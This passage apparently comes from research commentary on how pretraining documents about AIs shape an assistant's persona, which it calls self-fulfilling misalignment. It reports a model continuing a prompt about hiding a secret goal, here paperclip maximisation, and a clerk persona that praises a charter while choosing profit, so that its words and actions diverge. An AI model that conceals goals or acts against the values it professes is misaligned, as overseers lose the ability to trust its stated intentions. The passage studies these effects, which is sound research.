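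In one of their examples, they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a secret goal and let it continue. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. That goal is unlikely to have come from post-training. But the prompt had already stated that a secret goal existed, so the answer shows only that the model could complete a familiar story, not that it would pursue paperclips in practice.

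For self-fulfilling misalignment, the account predicts that descriptions of AIs should affect how the Assistant behaves, because the Assistant is an AI, and that they should do so even in situations the documents don't mention. The results on the unmatched questions fit this. So does persona binding, since the same pretraining had different effects depending on which character the conversations expressed.

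The weak effect of stories about good AIs is harder to explain, because Marks and colleagues expect such role models to help. It is also hard to explain why the clerk endorses the charter while choosing the cheapest crew. A few examples of choosing profit could reveal a profit-seeking character, as the account would predict, but that character would have to be a hypocrite to keep praising the charter. A simpler possibility is that the model learned what to say and what to do separately.

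The account also fits opposite outcomes, since it can explain lasting influence from the documents as something the Assistant inherited and fading influence as a sign that post-training selected a different character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and they leave open whether some of the assistant's goals could come from outside the Assistant character.

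Researchers could run a stricter test by training one model on documents about AIs that make misaligned choices, and another on the same documents with human employees in place of the AIs. They would then give both models the same dilemmas, first telling them that they are an AI and then that they are a human employee. If the models learn about characters, each model's choices should change mainly when the prompt names the kind of character in its training documents. If both models' choices change equally under both prompts, the models have learned a general preference for one kind of option, and whether the documents were about AIs or humans made no difference.
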